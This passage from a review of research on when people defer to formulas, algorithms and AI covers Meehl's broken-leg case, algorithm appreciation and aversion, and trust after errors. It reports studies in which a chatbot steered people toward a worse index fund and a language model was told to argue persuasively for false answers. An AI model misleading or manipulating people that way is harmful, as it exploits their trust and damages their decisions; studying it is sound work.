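2. This case is of the same kind as the cases that showed this.
3. I cannot tell when the system errs.
4. So I should follow it.

The first premise is well supported for many formulas, though nobody could test it for Asimov's unexplained Machines. But it assumes that people agree on what the system should predict or achieve. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected. Both sides called ballistics experts, but their dispute was mainly about what a bullet should do. As Dawes recounts, two researchers got the policymakers to name three aims: stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet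 on each aim. The policymakers could not agree on how much each aim should count, so the researchers weighted the aims equally and found a bullet that beat the existing one on all three, which the city adopted.

Dawes presents this as a success for equal weights, but the city was also lucky that one bullet improved on the old one in every respect. Eight of the bullets were ones that no other bullet matched or beat on both stopping power and safety. Any sensible weighting would have picked one of these eight, but the choice among them depended on how much an attacker's injuries matter compared with an officer's safety, which no record of past accuracy can settle.

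The second premise fails when conditions change. Recht observes that if the future is completely unlike the past, experts and formulas are equally unable to predict it. Most changes are smaller, and a person may hear of them before they appear in the data. If a prison starts a treatment programme in January, a table of two-year reoffending rates cannot fully reflect it for at least two years, while a parole officer can read the announcement. The officer may well overestimate the programme's effect, but will know that the old table may be out of date.

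Meehl himself supplied the best-known challenge to the third premise. In his example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table, because its prediction is almost certainly wrong.

Experts too often think they see a "broken leg", an unusual fact that justifies overruling a statistical rule. Suppose a rule is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an expert who is good at spotting its mistakes overrules it in ten. The rule is wrong in four of those ten, twice its usual rate. Overruling it corrects four answers and spoils six, so accuracy falls to 78%. An override improves the expected accuracy only if the rule is more likely wrong than right in that case. Jack Sawyer's 1966 review found no advantage for clinicians even when they had extra information, such as interviews,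 so either broken legs are rare or clinicians are poor at recognising them.

Meehl proposed counting how often clinicians are right when they overrule the statistical table, and ignoring their exceptions if the table still does better. "Always the actuary will have the final word," he wrote. Recht objects that the people affected care about their own outcome, not the average. That is true, but a patient who knows nothing beyond the file still has the best chance with the method that is right most often for similar files.

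Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion can be bad advice for a group. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time and each of 15 doctors is right 70% of the time. Each doctor would do better by following the system. Yet if the doctors' errors are independent, the majority of the 15 will be right about 95% of the time. Real doctors share textbooks and teachers, so the majority's advantage would be smaller and might disappear. But if they all follow the system, they all make its mistakes, and a patient who asks for a second opinion gets the same answer.

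### AI as an epistemic authority

Philosophers have recently applied the same argument to AI. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) starts from the idea of an epistemic authority, someone much better placed than you to find the truth on some subject. Some AI systems may qualify. On one view, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, users should then replace their own reasons with the system's answer, because mixing the two risks making the result less accurate. This is an argument for giving advice a weight close to 1 when the adviser is far better.

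Lange objects that even a reliable system may have missed something the user knows. Users may assume that it has already considered their reasons, and an opaque system gives them little chance to find out. It also shows none of the hesitation that might make them doubt a human expert. Lange's alternative is to defer by default but to withhold or revisit deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which the system has proved itself.
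- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

These exceptions cover changed conditions and broken-leg cases, but the last one is too permissive. The expert who lowered accuracy to 78% could have had a reason that satisfied it in all ten cases. Meehl's count would show whether such reasons are good enough to act on. The third exception works only while some authorities remain independent, and they won't if everyone consults the same system. Lange also expects the approach to preserve human skill by keeping experts engaged, but an expert who defers in nearly every case may get little practice.

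*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that high predictive accuracy does not give an AI system genuine expertise, and so opposes the idea that people have a duty to rely on it. That may be right about expertise, but it doesn't settle whether people should rely on the system. A thermometer has no expertise, yet a nurse should normally trust its reading over her own hand on a patient's forehead. She needs evidence that it works and some way of noticing when it is broken. Lange's standard requires sustained accuracy, continuing checks and a means of detecting failure, and few current AI systems easily qualify. Lange thinks some narrow medical-imaging systems come close, provided they have passed rigorous clinical trials and doctors can question an odd result.

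## When people follow a machine's advice over a person's

Few people who take a machine's advice know how formulas have performed against experts. Psychologists have therefore also studied whether people who know nothing about a machine's record give its advice more weight than a person's. Such comparisons can easily mislead. Patients who prefer a surgeon's advice to a program's may simply think surgeons know more, and managers who overrule a computer's sales forecast might have overruled a colleague too.

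### One number, two labels

One way to test whether people favor a machine's advice is to give everyone the same advice and change only the label. Logg and colleagues had people make an estimate, then revise it after seeing a number labeled as coming from either people or an algorithm. In the first experiments both labels were true, because the number was an average of earlier participants' guesses, which is both a summary of what people think and the output of a very simple algorithm. Since the advice was the same under both labels, any difference in how much weight people gave it came from what they assumed about its source.

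In the first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and could win $10 for an accurate final answer. After their first guess, they were given advice of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. On average, they moved 45% of the way toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from other people. At those rates, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would end at 152 with the algorithm's advice and 149 with the human advice. Older participants relied on the algorithm as much as younger ones did, and people who were good with numbers relied on it slightly more.

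Logg and colleagues named this effect algorithm appreciation, and found it in several other tasks.

| Task | Source on the human label | Weight with the human label | Weight with the algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a man's weight | Average of earlier participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predicting songs' chart positions | 275 participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
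| Guessing the man's weight again | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| A further visual estimate | One person picked from 314 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

In the attraction task, people read a description of a man or woman and predicted how that person would rate a stranger's looks, sense of humour and company at dinner. The researchers chose it as the most subjective task they could think of. People gave an algorithm's advice over 0.1 more weight than a person's. The researchers then asked 119 other academics to predict this result, with a chance of a $100 bonus for accuracy. On average, the academics expected the person's advice to get 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's. Senior academics predicted no better than graduate students.

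People preferred the algorithm about as strongly when the human advice came from dozens or hundreds of people as when it came from "another participant". Doubts about relying on a single stranger are therefore only part of the explanation at most. The label "another participant" means that the adviser is one stranger, as well as human. One stranger is probably a poor judge of weight, so preferring an algorithm in that case may be sensible.

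Algorithm appreciation also falls far short of deference. In the last experiment in the table, people knew that the human advice came from one person and that the algorithm used estimates from 314. The best weight is about 0.5 for the single person and close to 1 for the algorithm, so people underused both, especially the algorithm. If everyone's errors are independent and unbiased, a person who gives one peer's advice a weight of 0.24 has an expected squared error 27% above the minimum. A person who gives the average of 314 people a weight of 0.34 keeps 44% of the original squared error, although following the advice fully would have removed nearly all of it.

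### Competing with one's own opinion

People are less likely to choose an algorithm over their own judgement than over another person's. Logg and colleagues asked 403 people to rank an American state by its number of departing airline passengers. Before making any estimate, each person chose whose answer would determine their bonus. Of those choosing between the algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm and themselves. Both groups had about the same confidence in the algorithm, but people had more confidence in their own estimates than in a stranger's.

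Some earlier evidence of algorithm aversion came from studies that asked people to choose between an algorithm and themselves. Those results may partly reflect people's high opinion of their own judgement, which would also lead them to ignore human advice. However, the 88% figure probably overstates how much people prefer algorithms to other people. Participants read that the algorithm was a "sophisticated model, put together by thoughtful analysts", but they read no such praise of the other participant.

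Experts did not show this preference for algorithms. Logg and colleagues gave the same advice to 301 members of the public and 70 American national security professionals. Both groups guessed the man's weight and forecast whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack that year, and whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by July 2017. The public again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, and their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from the algorithm.

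This is weak evidence that experts should have listened more, because the advice was poor on one of the three events. It gave the sanctions a 12% chance, and they came two days before the deadline. Logg and colleagues scored forecasts from 0 (perfect) to 2 (confidently wrong). Someone who adopted all three pieces of advice would have averaged 0.68, which is worse than the 0.50 they would have scored by answering "50%" every time. The public presumably gained from the advice because their own first forecasts were even worse. With only three events, a different outcome in one could have made the professionals' caution look wise.

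### Harder questions

People also rely on algorithms more when a question is hard. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) had about 1,500 participants count the people in photographs of crowds across three experiments. The crowds ranged from 15 to 5,000 people, and each easy picture was an enlarged corner of a hard one. The advice came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the correct number.

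In the first experiment, people gave the algorithm's advice 0.11 more weight than the crowd's on easy pictures and about 0.14 more on hard ones. That increase of 0.036 is small compared with the general effect of difficulty, since people gave even the crowd's advice about 0.13 more weight on hard pictures than on easy ones. In the second experiment, each person saw both kinds of advice. The preference for the algorithm was too small to distinguish from chance on easy pictures, but it was about 0.07 on hard ones.

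Relying more on advice as questions get harder makes sense if a person's error grows faster than the adviser's. But a crowd that is hard for a person to count may also be hard for an algorithm, and participants had no information about how the algorithm's accuracy changed with crowd size.

In the third experiment, half the advice was twice the correct number. People gave this bad advice less weight than good advice, and the drop was slightly larger for the algorithm (more than 0.14) than for the crowd (0.11). They still gave the algorithm's bad advice more weight than the crowd's. Nobody told them the right answers, so they were reacting to numbers that looked implausible rather than showing the loss of trust that can follow when people see a machine proved wrong.

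Bogert and colleagues also report that difficulty changed how people treated bad advice. Their estimates imply that on hard pictures, people weighted advice that was double the correct answer about as heavily as accurate advice. If so, people preferred the algorithm most on the pictures where they were least able to notice its mistakes.

Not every study finds that difficulty has this effect. In the first experiment by Logg and colleagues, people who found the task harder did not rely on advice more. Bogert and colleagues cite another study in which reliance on algorithms fell as tasks became harder. Bogert and colleagues' own experiments controlled difficulty more carefully but used only one kind of task, with a definite numerical answer.

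### Medicine, taste and morals

Many studies of other tasks find that people prefer advice from a person. Logg and colleagues describe a 2006 study in which people imagined being patients and more often followed a recommendation to have an operation when it came from a doctor than from a computer. In other studies, people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's. Unlike the labelling experiments, these comparisons do not isolate the effect of whether the advice comes from a person or a machine, because doctors have medical training and friends know each other's tastes.

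More recent work on health suggests a milder reluctance. In an experiment in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, people took longer to accept advice from an algorithm than from a human but agreed with both equally often. In *People trust human nurses more than AI*, Dolan (2026) describes a study that found people considered nurses' health advice more credible than AI's, although the content of the advice often mattered more than its source.

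Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, ran four Facebook advertisements offering either dating or financial advice from either a person or an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8% of people clicked on the human version and 1.6% on the algorithmic one. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% and 0.5%. A click may show curiosity more than trust, but curiosity alone doesn't easily explain a fourfold gap for dating and almost none for finance.

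Castelo and his co-authors think that people trust algorithms with tasks that seem objective, meaning based on measurable facts, and distrust them with tasks that seem to need intuition. In one of their experiments, everyone predicted a stock index. Some people read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that prices depend on feelings and intuition. Reliance on an algorithm averaged 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. The gap disappeared among people who had read that algorithms can create art and understand emotions.

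Advertisers can use this effect. In a further experiment in Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), more people clicked on algorithmic dating advice when the advertisement described objective, quantifiable data as the best way to choose whom to date. The researchers recommend this approach to marketers, but it gives people no evidence that the particular algorithm is any good, so any trust it creates is not calibrated to the algorithm's quality.

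A difference in tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with the attraction experiment, in which people gave more weight to an algorithm's advice about romance. Participants in that experiment were predicting how somebody else would rate a stranger, a question with a numerical answer and no effect on their own lives. The Facebook users were considering advice about whom they themselves should date.

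The title of Bigman and Gray's 2018 paper states their finding: *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. But accepting a machine's advice is different from letting it decide. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026), Landes, Francis and Everett found that people do sometimes follow AI advice on moral questions.

### Capability and personal treatment

A simple rule may explain most of this disagreement. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) proposes that people prefer AI to a human only if the AI seems more capable at the task and the task does not seem to need personal treatment. Otherwise, they prefer the human.

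To test the rule, they pooled 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. The studies covered 93 kinds of decision, and coders rated each kind on both conditions. People preferred AI when both conditions were met (*d* = 0.27) and humans otherwise (*d* = −0.50). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than one of the human 58% of the time when both conditions were met, and 36% of the time otherwise.

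The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* divides the results further. With eight outliers removed, the average effects were as follows, with positive numbers meaning a preference for AI:

| | AI seems more capable | AI does not seem more capable |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal treatment seems unnecessary** | 0.27 | −0.47 |
| **Personal treatment seems necessary** | −0.43 | −0.36 |

People were no more averse to the AI when neither condition was met than when only one was, which fits a rule that requires both. The lower left figure is the most informative because people there preferred the human even though the AI seemed better at the task, so they were not simply choosing the adviser that seemed more capable.

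The rule is easiest to apply to sales forecasting, such as predicting how many units of a product a company will sell next month. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives this as a task in which people favour AI. They think AI does this better than a person, and a product has no personal circumstances to consider.

AI has matched or exceeded people at diagnosing skin cancer, according to MIT Sloan, but patients still want a person to consider their particular case. Jackson Lu, one of Qin's co-authors, argues in MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) that people want to see themselves as unique and think AI handles everyone by the same routine. That wish may lead them to a worse diagnosis, although patients who value a doctor's attention for its own sake could still get it from a doctor who uses the program.

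Under this rule, recruiters and applicants may react differently when a company uses AI to screen job applications. A recruiter with a thousand CVs may see an impersonal sorting task that a machine does better, while an applicant may think that no program could understand the two-year gap in her career. The same is true of fraud detection, another task for which MIT reports that people favour AI. To the department, the program that flags requests for Universal Credit advances is sorting files, but a claimant with an innocent explanation for an odd bank statement will want a person to hear it. In both cases, the people who choose the system are more likely to favour it than the people it assesses.

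The rule predicts averages, and individual studies vary a great deal. Going by Qin and colleagues' figures, even where both conditions held, four-fifths of comparable studies would have effects between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would find that people preferred the human. The ratings also came from coders rather than participants, and a coder's opinion of what AI can do may differ considerably from that of a participant in a 2002 study.

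The rule works better than some alternatives. Qin and colleagues repeated the analysis, replacing one or both of the rule's conditions with ratings of how analytical or emotional each task was, and no version reliably identified the tasks in which people preferred AI. This suggests that the contrast between objective and subjective tasks does not fully explain these preferences, although a task can be objective without being especially analytical.

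Their results also complicate the idea that familiarity leads people to prefer machines. Aversion was stronger in countries with more internet use and higher levels of education. Countries differ in many other ways, but if exposure to computers were enough to make people prefer them, the opposite pattern would be more likely. Qin and colleagues also found that people were more favourable to physical robots than to software. Zehnle and colleagues, who found that aversion had faded over the years, reported that people responded worst to AI with a body. These two large reviews conflict, so it is unclear whether having a body makes people more or less favourable to a robot.

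### Why a machine's answer can seem better

One explanation for algorithm appreciation is that people assume machines are objective and exact. The communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar named this assumption the machine heuristic. It is a mental shortcut that lets people judge an answer by its source without examining how the machine produced it. *A Double-Edged Algorithm Attitude*, a 2026 study, summarises research in which people considered algorithms more consistent than humans and less prone to emotion, overload and bias.

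When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define "algorithm", 42% described mathematics or calculation, 26% a step-by-step procedure and 14% a formula or logic. One person wrote that an algorithm should give the same result for the same input "exactly and consistently". The algorithm in the weight experiment would do so, but it only averaged people's guesses, so its answer still contained any bias those people shared.

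Colombatto and Fleming tested this more directly in *Illusions of Confidence in Artificial Systems*. In seven experiments, described in HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, people watched a human or an AI make decisions and judged how confident the decision-maker was. They rated the AI as more confident even when it behaved identically to the human. The difference was smaller when the task was to categorise emotions, as one would expect if people think of machines as exact. But the experiments measured how confident the AI seemed, and people do not always believe a confident adviser.

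The machine heuristic predicts that people will favour machines most on factual questions. A study by Paolo Riva and colleagues, described in PsyPost's *People are more likely to conform to artificial intelligence in objective tasks*, supports this, as do the Facebook advertisements. Logg and colleagues' results fit less well, because people preferred the algorithm about as much for songs as for a man's weight. Perhaps people see any question with a numerical answer as suited to a machine.

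The same assumption could also lead people to judge machines harshly. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* reviews research on the "perfect automation schema", the expectation that a machine will make no mistakes. To someone with this expectation, any error looks like proof that the machine is defective. This may be why people penalised bad advice about crowds slightly more when it came from an algorithm.

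People may also prefer a machine because they do not expect it to betray them. In the experiments in *Till Tech Do Us Part*, fear of betrayal made people less willing to let a human financial expert decide for them, and reduced their later earnings by 20%. They showed no such fear of an algorithmic expert. People who think an algorithm has no reason to cheat them may prefer it even if they do not think it is more accurate.

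An algorithm's advice can serve the interests of the company that owns it, even if the algorithm has no motives of its own. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), a chatbot recommended one of two index funds, one of which was strictly better. When it promoted the worse fund, the share of people who chose the better one fell by almost 30 percentage points. Telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice did not reduce its influence. Paid human advisers also steered people, but less effectively.

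### After ChatGPT

Most of this evidence predates AI that people can talk to. The studies in Qin and colleagues' supplement date from 2000 to 2022, and ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. In the labelling experiments, the adviser gave a single number and could not answer questions. A chatbot can ask about someone's circumstances and adapt its advice to them, so people may no longer assume that AI is impersonal. If they think it can treat them personally, the second condition in Qin and colleagues' rule may exclude fewer tasks.

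Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, ran an experiment similar to the older ones, but with a language model. Students in a Japanese laboratory estimated how much of a news article was written by a human and how much by an AI, then saw an estimate from ChatGPT or from another student. They gave more weight to ChatGPT. But ChatGPT's estimates were also better, so the label may not explain the whole difference. A 2026 revision of the paper also compares ChatGPT with experts in linguistics. In the main experiment, students relied more on ChatGPT than on the experts, but they relied more on the experts when the comparison used a later round. Fu and Hanaki suspect that beliefs about AI's ability to detect AI-written text had changed in the meantime.

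A preference for AI does not always affect what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. People rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but also more sycophantic. Donations did not differ between the three groups.

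Two reviews suggest that people's attitudes towards machine advice often differ from their behaviour. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation of algorithms was stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour. A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* found that people had no clear preference when they only evaluated advice, but preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it. That preference was weaker when the decision mattered little to them personally, which may explain why people who estimated strangers' weights for a small prize were willing to act on an algorithm's advice.

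*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concluded that neither aversion nor appreciation adequately explains people's behaviour in general, because people underuse some good systems and rely too much on some bad ones. The donation and index fund experiments illustrate how much the kind of decision matters. In the index fund experiment, one fund was better for everybody, so a persuasive adviser could change people's minds about a fact. How much to give to charity depends largely on a person's values, and people can admire an adviser's reasoning without changing those.

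## How errors and feedback change trust

Most experiments that compare machine and human advice measure first impressions. But a person who uses the same system every day sees some of its successes and failures, which may raise or lower their trust in it.

### An operator and a pump

Some of the earliest detailed studies of how errors affect trust come from industrial control. The psychologists Bonnie Muir, Neville Moray and John Lee had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, where they could control a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. The researchers then introduced faults and asked people how much they trusted the automation.

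In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray reported that people used the controllers they trusted and took over from those they distrusted. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even if it made no difference to how well the plant ran. Lee (1992) found in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* that the effect of a fault lasted for several trials. Lee and See describe the pattern as exponential, with an effect that is largest immediately and then fades.

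Trust alone did not determine whether operators ran the pump by hand or left it to the machine. Lee and Moray proposed that operators tend to hand over control when their trust in the machine exceeds their confidence in their own ability to do the job by hand. In Lee's experiments, a model that combined trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias for or against automation explained 61% to 87% of the variance in how much people used the controllers.

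Suppose we measure an operator's trust in a controller by how likely she thinks it is to handle the next batch correctly, and her trust starts at 0.80. Each success closes 10% of the gap between her trust and 1, and each failure removes 40% of her trust.

| Event | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 |
| Five successes | 0.88 |
| One failure | 0.53 |
| Five more successes | 0.72 |
| Nine more successes | 0.89 |

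The controller needs fourteen successes to make up for one failure. In the long run this leaves the operator too suspicious. If the controller handles a share *p* of batches correctly, her average trust settles at the level where expected gains equal expected losses:

0.1 × *p* × (1 − trust) = 0.4 × (1 − *p*) × trust

For a controller that is right nine times in ten, that level is 0.69. Her average trust would match the controller's accuracy only if successes and failures changed it by the same percentage. Real operators, like this invented one, seem to react more strongly to failures, since Lee and See report that an automated system's worst behaviour tends to determine how much people trust it. This can be sensible caution when a failure does far more harm than a success does good, but it makes trust a poor estimate of how often the system is right.

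Now suppose the operator's confidence in her own skill is 0.70. After the failure her trust is only 0.53, so she switches to manual control. Five more successes would persuade her to switch back, but she can't see any while the controller is off, so her trust stays at 0.53. A colleague with the same trust but only 0.50 confidence in his own skill leaves the controller on, and his trust fully recovers after fourteen good batches. Lee and See think feedback loops like this help explain why small differences in initial trust can lead some people to automate everything and others to do everything by hand. They also cite a study in which a navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way.

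The loop cannot fully explain why trust recovers slowly. In the experiment by Love and colleagues on blue and orange displays, people kept seeing the program's recommendations after it erred, but the weight they gave its advice recovered only partly.

The type of fault matters as well as the number. According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one, presumably because people can learn to work around a consistent error. A fault in one controller did not reduce trust in others that worked independently, so trust in these plants was fairly specific to each controller.

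The source of the initial 0.80 is less clear. Muir expected trust in machines to develop as trust between people often does, from predictability to dependability and then to faith. Muir and Moray found the reverse order, with faith mattering most at the beginning. Lee and See suggest this was because the operators had read about the automation's purpose before they saw it work. But Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the study with undergraduates and did not find that faith was the best predictor of trust, so the order remains uncertain.

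### Betting against the better forecaster

An operator who takes over after a fault may be better at the job than the automatic controller. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people also reject a machine after watching it outperform a person.

In the first of five studies, 361 people acted as business-school admissions officers. They read eight facts about a former applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how the student had ranked among classmates on a combined measure of grades, reputation and career success. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts. One group first saw 15 of the model's predictions along with the correct answers. A second group made 15 predictions of their own and saw the answers, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's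 would determine their bonus for ten new applicants.

In all four studies that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Across the five studies, 741 people saw the model and a human forecast the same cases. The 610 who saw the model do better were still among the people least likely to choose it. Seeing the human's errors, which were usually larger than the model's, did not significantly reduce the number who chose the human. The pattern also held when the human forecaster was another participant, so people's pride in their own judgement cannot fully explain it.

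The admissions model was not very good, however. It missed a student's true position by about 23 percentile points on average, compared with 27 for the participants. If the students were spread evenly over the percentiles, somebody who ignored the facts and answered "50" every time would miss by 25 on average. People who lost confidence in the model were right that it predicted poorly, but they were wrong to think a person would do better, and that mistake cost them about 40 cents of a possible $10.

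Dietvorst and colleagues also used a task in which the model was much better than people. Participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, and their error was nearly twice the model's. They still turned against the model after seeing its results, but less strongly. Based on the published statistics, the correlation between seeing both forecasters perform and betting against the model was 0.38 in the first admissions study, but 0.12 and 0.15 in the two airline studies. In the smaller airline study, chance could explain the effect among people who had seen the model do better. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that a large enough advantage would presumably keep people using a model, but they do not know how large it would have to be.

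### Why a machine's mistake may count for more

One explanation is the "perfect automation schema", which leads people to see any error as proof of a defect. The idea comes from the psychologist Mary Dzindolet and her colleagues, whose work includes *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003).

Such a reaction can be logical if people expect perfection strongly enough. Suppose a man thinks there is a 90% chance that a new program is sound and never errs, and a 10% chance that it is defective and wrong half the time. He therefore expects it to be right 95% of the time. After a single error, he concludes that it is defective and lowers his estimate to 50%. If he also has a human adviser whom he firmly believes to be right 80% of the time, one error by that person doesn't change his estimate. His reasoning is correct given his beliefs, but even a sound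 program sometimes errs.

The second airline study, of 1,036 participants, partly supports this explanation. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six. They also expected to get 17 right themselves, while people actually got about two. Those who saw results lowered their expectations of both the model and themselves, but lost confidence only in the model. They also still thought the model was more likely than they were to give a perfect answer. Among people who thought this, 55% of those who had seen the model's results bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not. Disappointment that the model wasn't perfect can't fully explain why these people turned to their own forecasts, which they considered less likely to be perfect.

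Across seven experiments, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people also avoid algorithms because they assume, often wrongly, that an algorithm cannot learn from its mistakes. If so, people would expect practice to fix a person's errors but not a machine's. Participants in the *Algorithm Aversion* studies did rate humans as better at learning from mistakes, but they had little reason to. In the second study, people's estimates were off by an average of 29.1 percentile points during practice and 28.6 in the test that followed.

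A wish for control may also matter. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) replicated the finding that people are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can adjust its predictions.

Other evidence suggests that people do not always judge machines more harshly. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues (2000) in which people running a pasteurisation plant could hand control of a pump to either an automatic controller or what they thought was another operator. The same program ran the pump in both cases. When its performance declined, trust fell quickly whether people believed a machine or a person was in control. This experiment isolates the effect of that belief better than the forecasting studies, in which the model and the humans made different errors. However, people in the pump experiment were supervising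 continuous work, and may have been less forgiving of a colleague than the forecasters were of themselves.

### Advice with and without the right answers

Participants in the forecasting studies learned the right answer after every practice case. People often ask a chatbot for advice because they don't know the answer, and they may never find out. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments to see how much this difference matters.

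Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In the first three experiments, this was a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. Over the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it disagreed with the participant's original answer. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

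The table shows how many people adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and final question | Correct answers shown? | AI always right before | AI right half the time | AI never right before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: one the person was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second: one the person was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third: one the person had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
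| Third: one the person had confidently got right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

When people received feedback, they relied more on an adviser that had been right. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference, and chance could explain the gap between 38% and 48% in the last row. The third experiment is the strongest evidence that feedback was responsible, because Jones and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not.

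In the third experiment, the AI's final answer was false for everyone. Of the people who had learned to trust a good adviser, 67% gave up a correct answer because of its advice, although their average confidence in that answer had been about 95%. Feedback taught people which adviser to believe, but gave them little protection when a reliable adviser was wrong. Their trust matched the AI's record, which made its first false answer more persuasive.

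People without feedback could tell good advice from bad to some extent. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Yet by the fifth conversation, they trusted the AI that had always been wrong as much as the one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been confident enough to keep their own answer but not confident enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

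Feedback did not make people fully cautious either. In the first experiment, participants who had seen the AI fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them accepted its next answer on a question they were unsure about. They also couldn't tell whether it was making genuine mistakes or following instructions to mislead them, and rated the two explanations almost equally likely. The difference affects how people should use its advice. If a question has only two possible answers, an adviser that is deliberately wrong every time is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the other answer.

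### Trust that comes before the evidence

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones. Participants recruited online talked either to a newer language model or to another participant. The instructions called both "an advisor", though 94% of those who talked to the AI recognised it as one. Everyone saw the correct answers afterwards. Across all conversations, including those where they had agreed from the start, participants ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65%. When participants disagreed with their adviser in the first conversation, the AI persuaded 83% of them and the human 50%, before they had any record of the adviser's accuracy to judge by.

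This does not show that people prefer machines as such. The human advisers were ordinary participants who had to defend whichever answer the researchers gave them, and many knew little about the subject, so a physics teacher would have been a fairer comparison. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of their conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One, for example, tried to explain a balloon's behaviour by saying that helium makes it "defy gravity".

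Errors did reduce the AI's persuasiveness more than that of human advisers. In the fifth conversation, an AI that had been right every time persuaded 90% of participants, and one that had been right half the time persuaded 55%. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. This resembles what Dietvorst and colleagues found, but the AI started from a higher level. Even when it had been right only half the time, it was about as persuasive as a human who had been right every time.

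Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI and lose it rather than gain it. A perfect record raised the AI's success only from 83% to 90%, a difference that could be due to chance. However, most of the advice in the first conversation was true, and true answers were easier to defend. In a later analysis that adjusted for this, success rose from 74% to 90%. A good record therefore probably adds some trust, but people had most of that trust before the AI had established any record in the experiment.

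These results do not fit easily with the idea that people start out wary of a machine and slowly come to trust it. They more closely resemble the experience of Grace Weston in "Robbie", who was happy with the robot at first and began to worry only later. But most participants had probably talked to a chatbot before they came to the laboratory. Jones and colleagues cite a figure of more than 700 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. The students may have already built up trust over years of use, and researchers cannot tell from the experiment whether they did or whether they trusted the chatbot from first contact. To find out, researchers would need people who had never used such a system, and these people are now hard to find and unlikely to be typical.

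Even if people brought their trust from earlier use, it may not have been well founded. If the invented operator counted every result as a success unless somebody told her otherwise, her trust would rise from 0.80 to 0.98 after twenty batches without feedback, however many of them the controller had spoiled. By contrast, participants' reliance in the second experiment showed no systematic change over the five conversations, but five conversations in one sitting are a poor guide to what happens over hundreds.

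The first three experiments used students at one American university. The fourth had a broader sample but no group without feedback. None of the four paid people for correct answers, so participants may have had little reason to argue. The questions also had definite answers and little personal importance. People might resist more on questions about politics or ethics, or check more carefully if their own money were at stake.

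The feedback was unusually good because it came immediately and from a source that participants had no reason to doubt. People can check a weather forecast in a similar way by looking out of the window the next day. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice on changing careers may wait years for the result, and even then will not know how the other career would have gone.

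## How reliable automation leads people to stop checking

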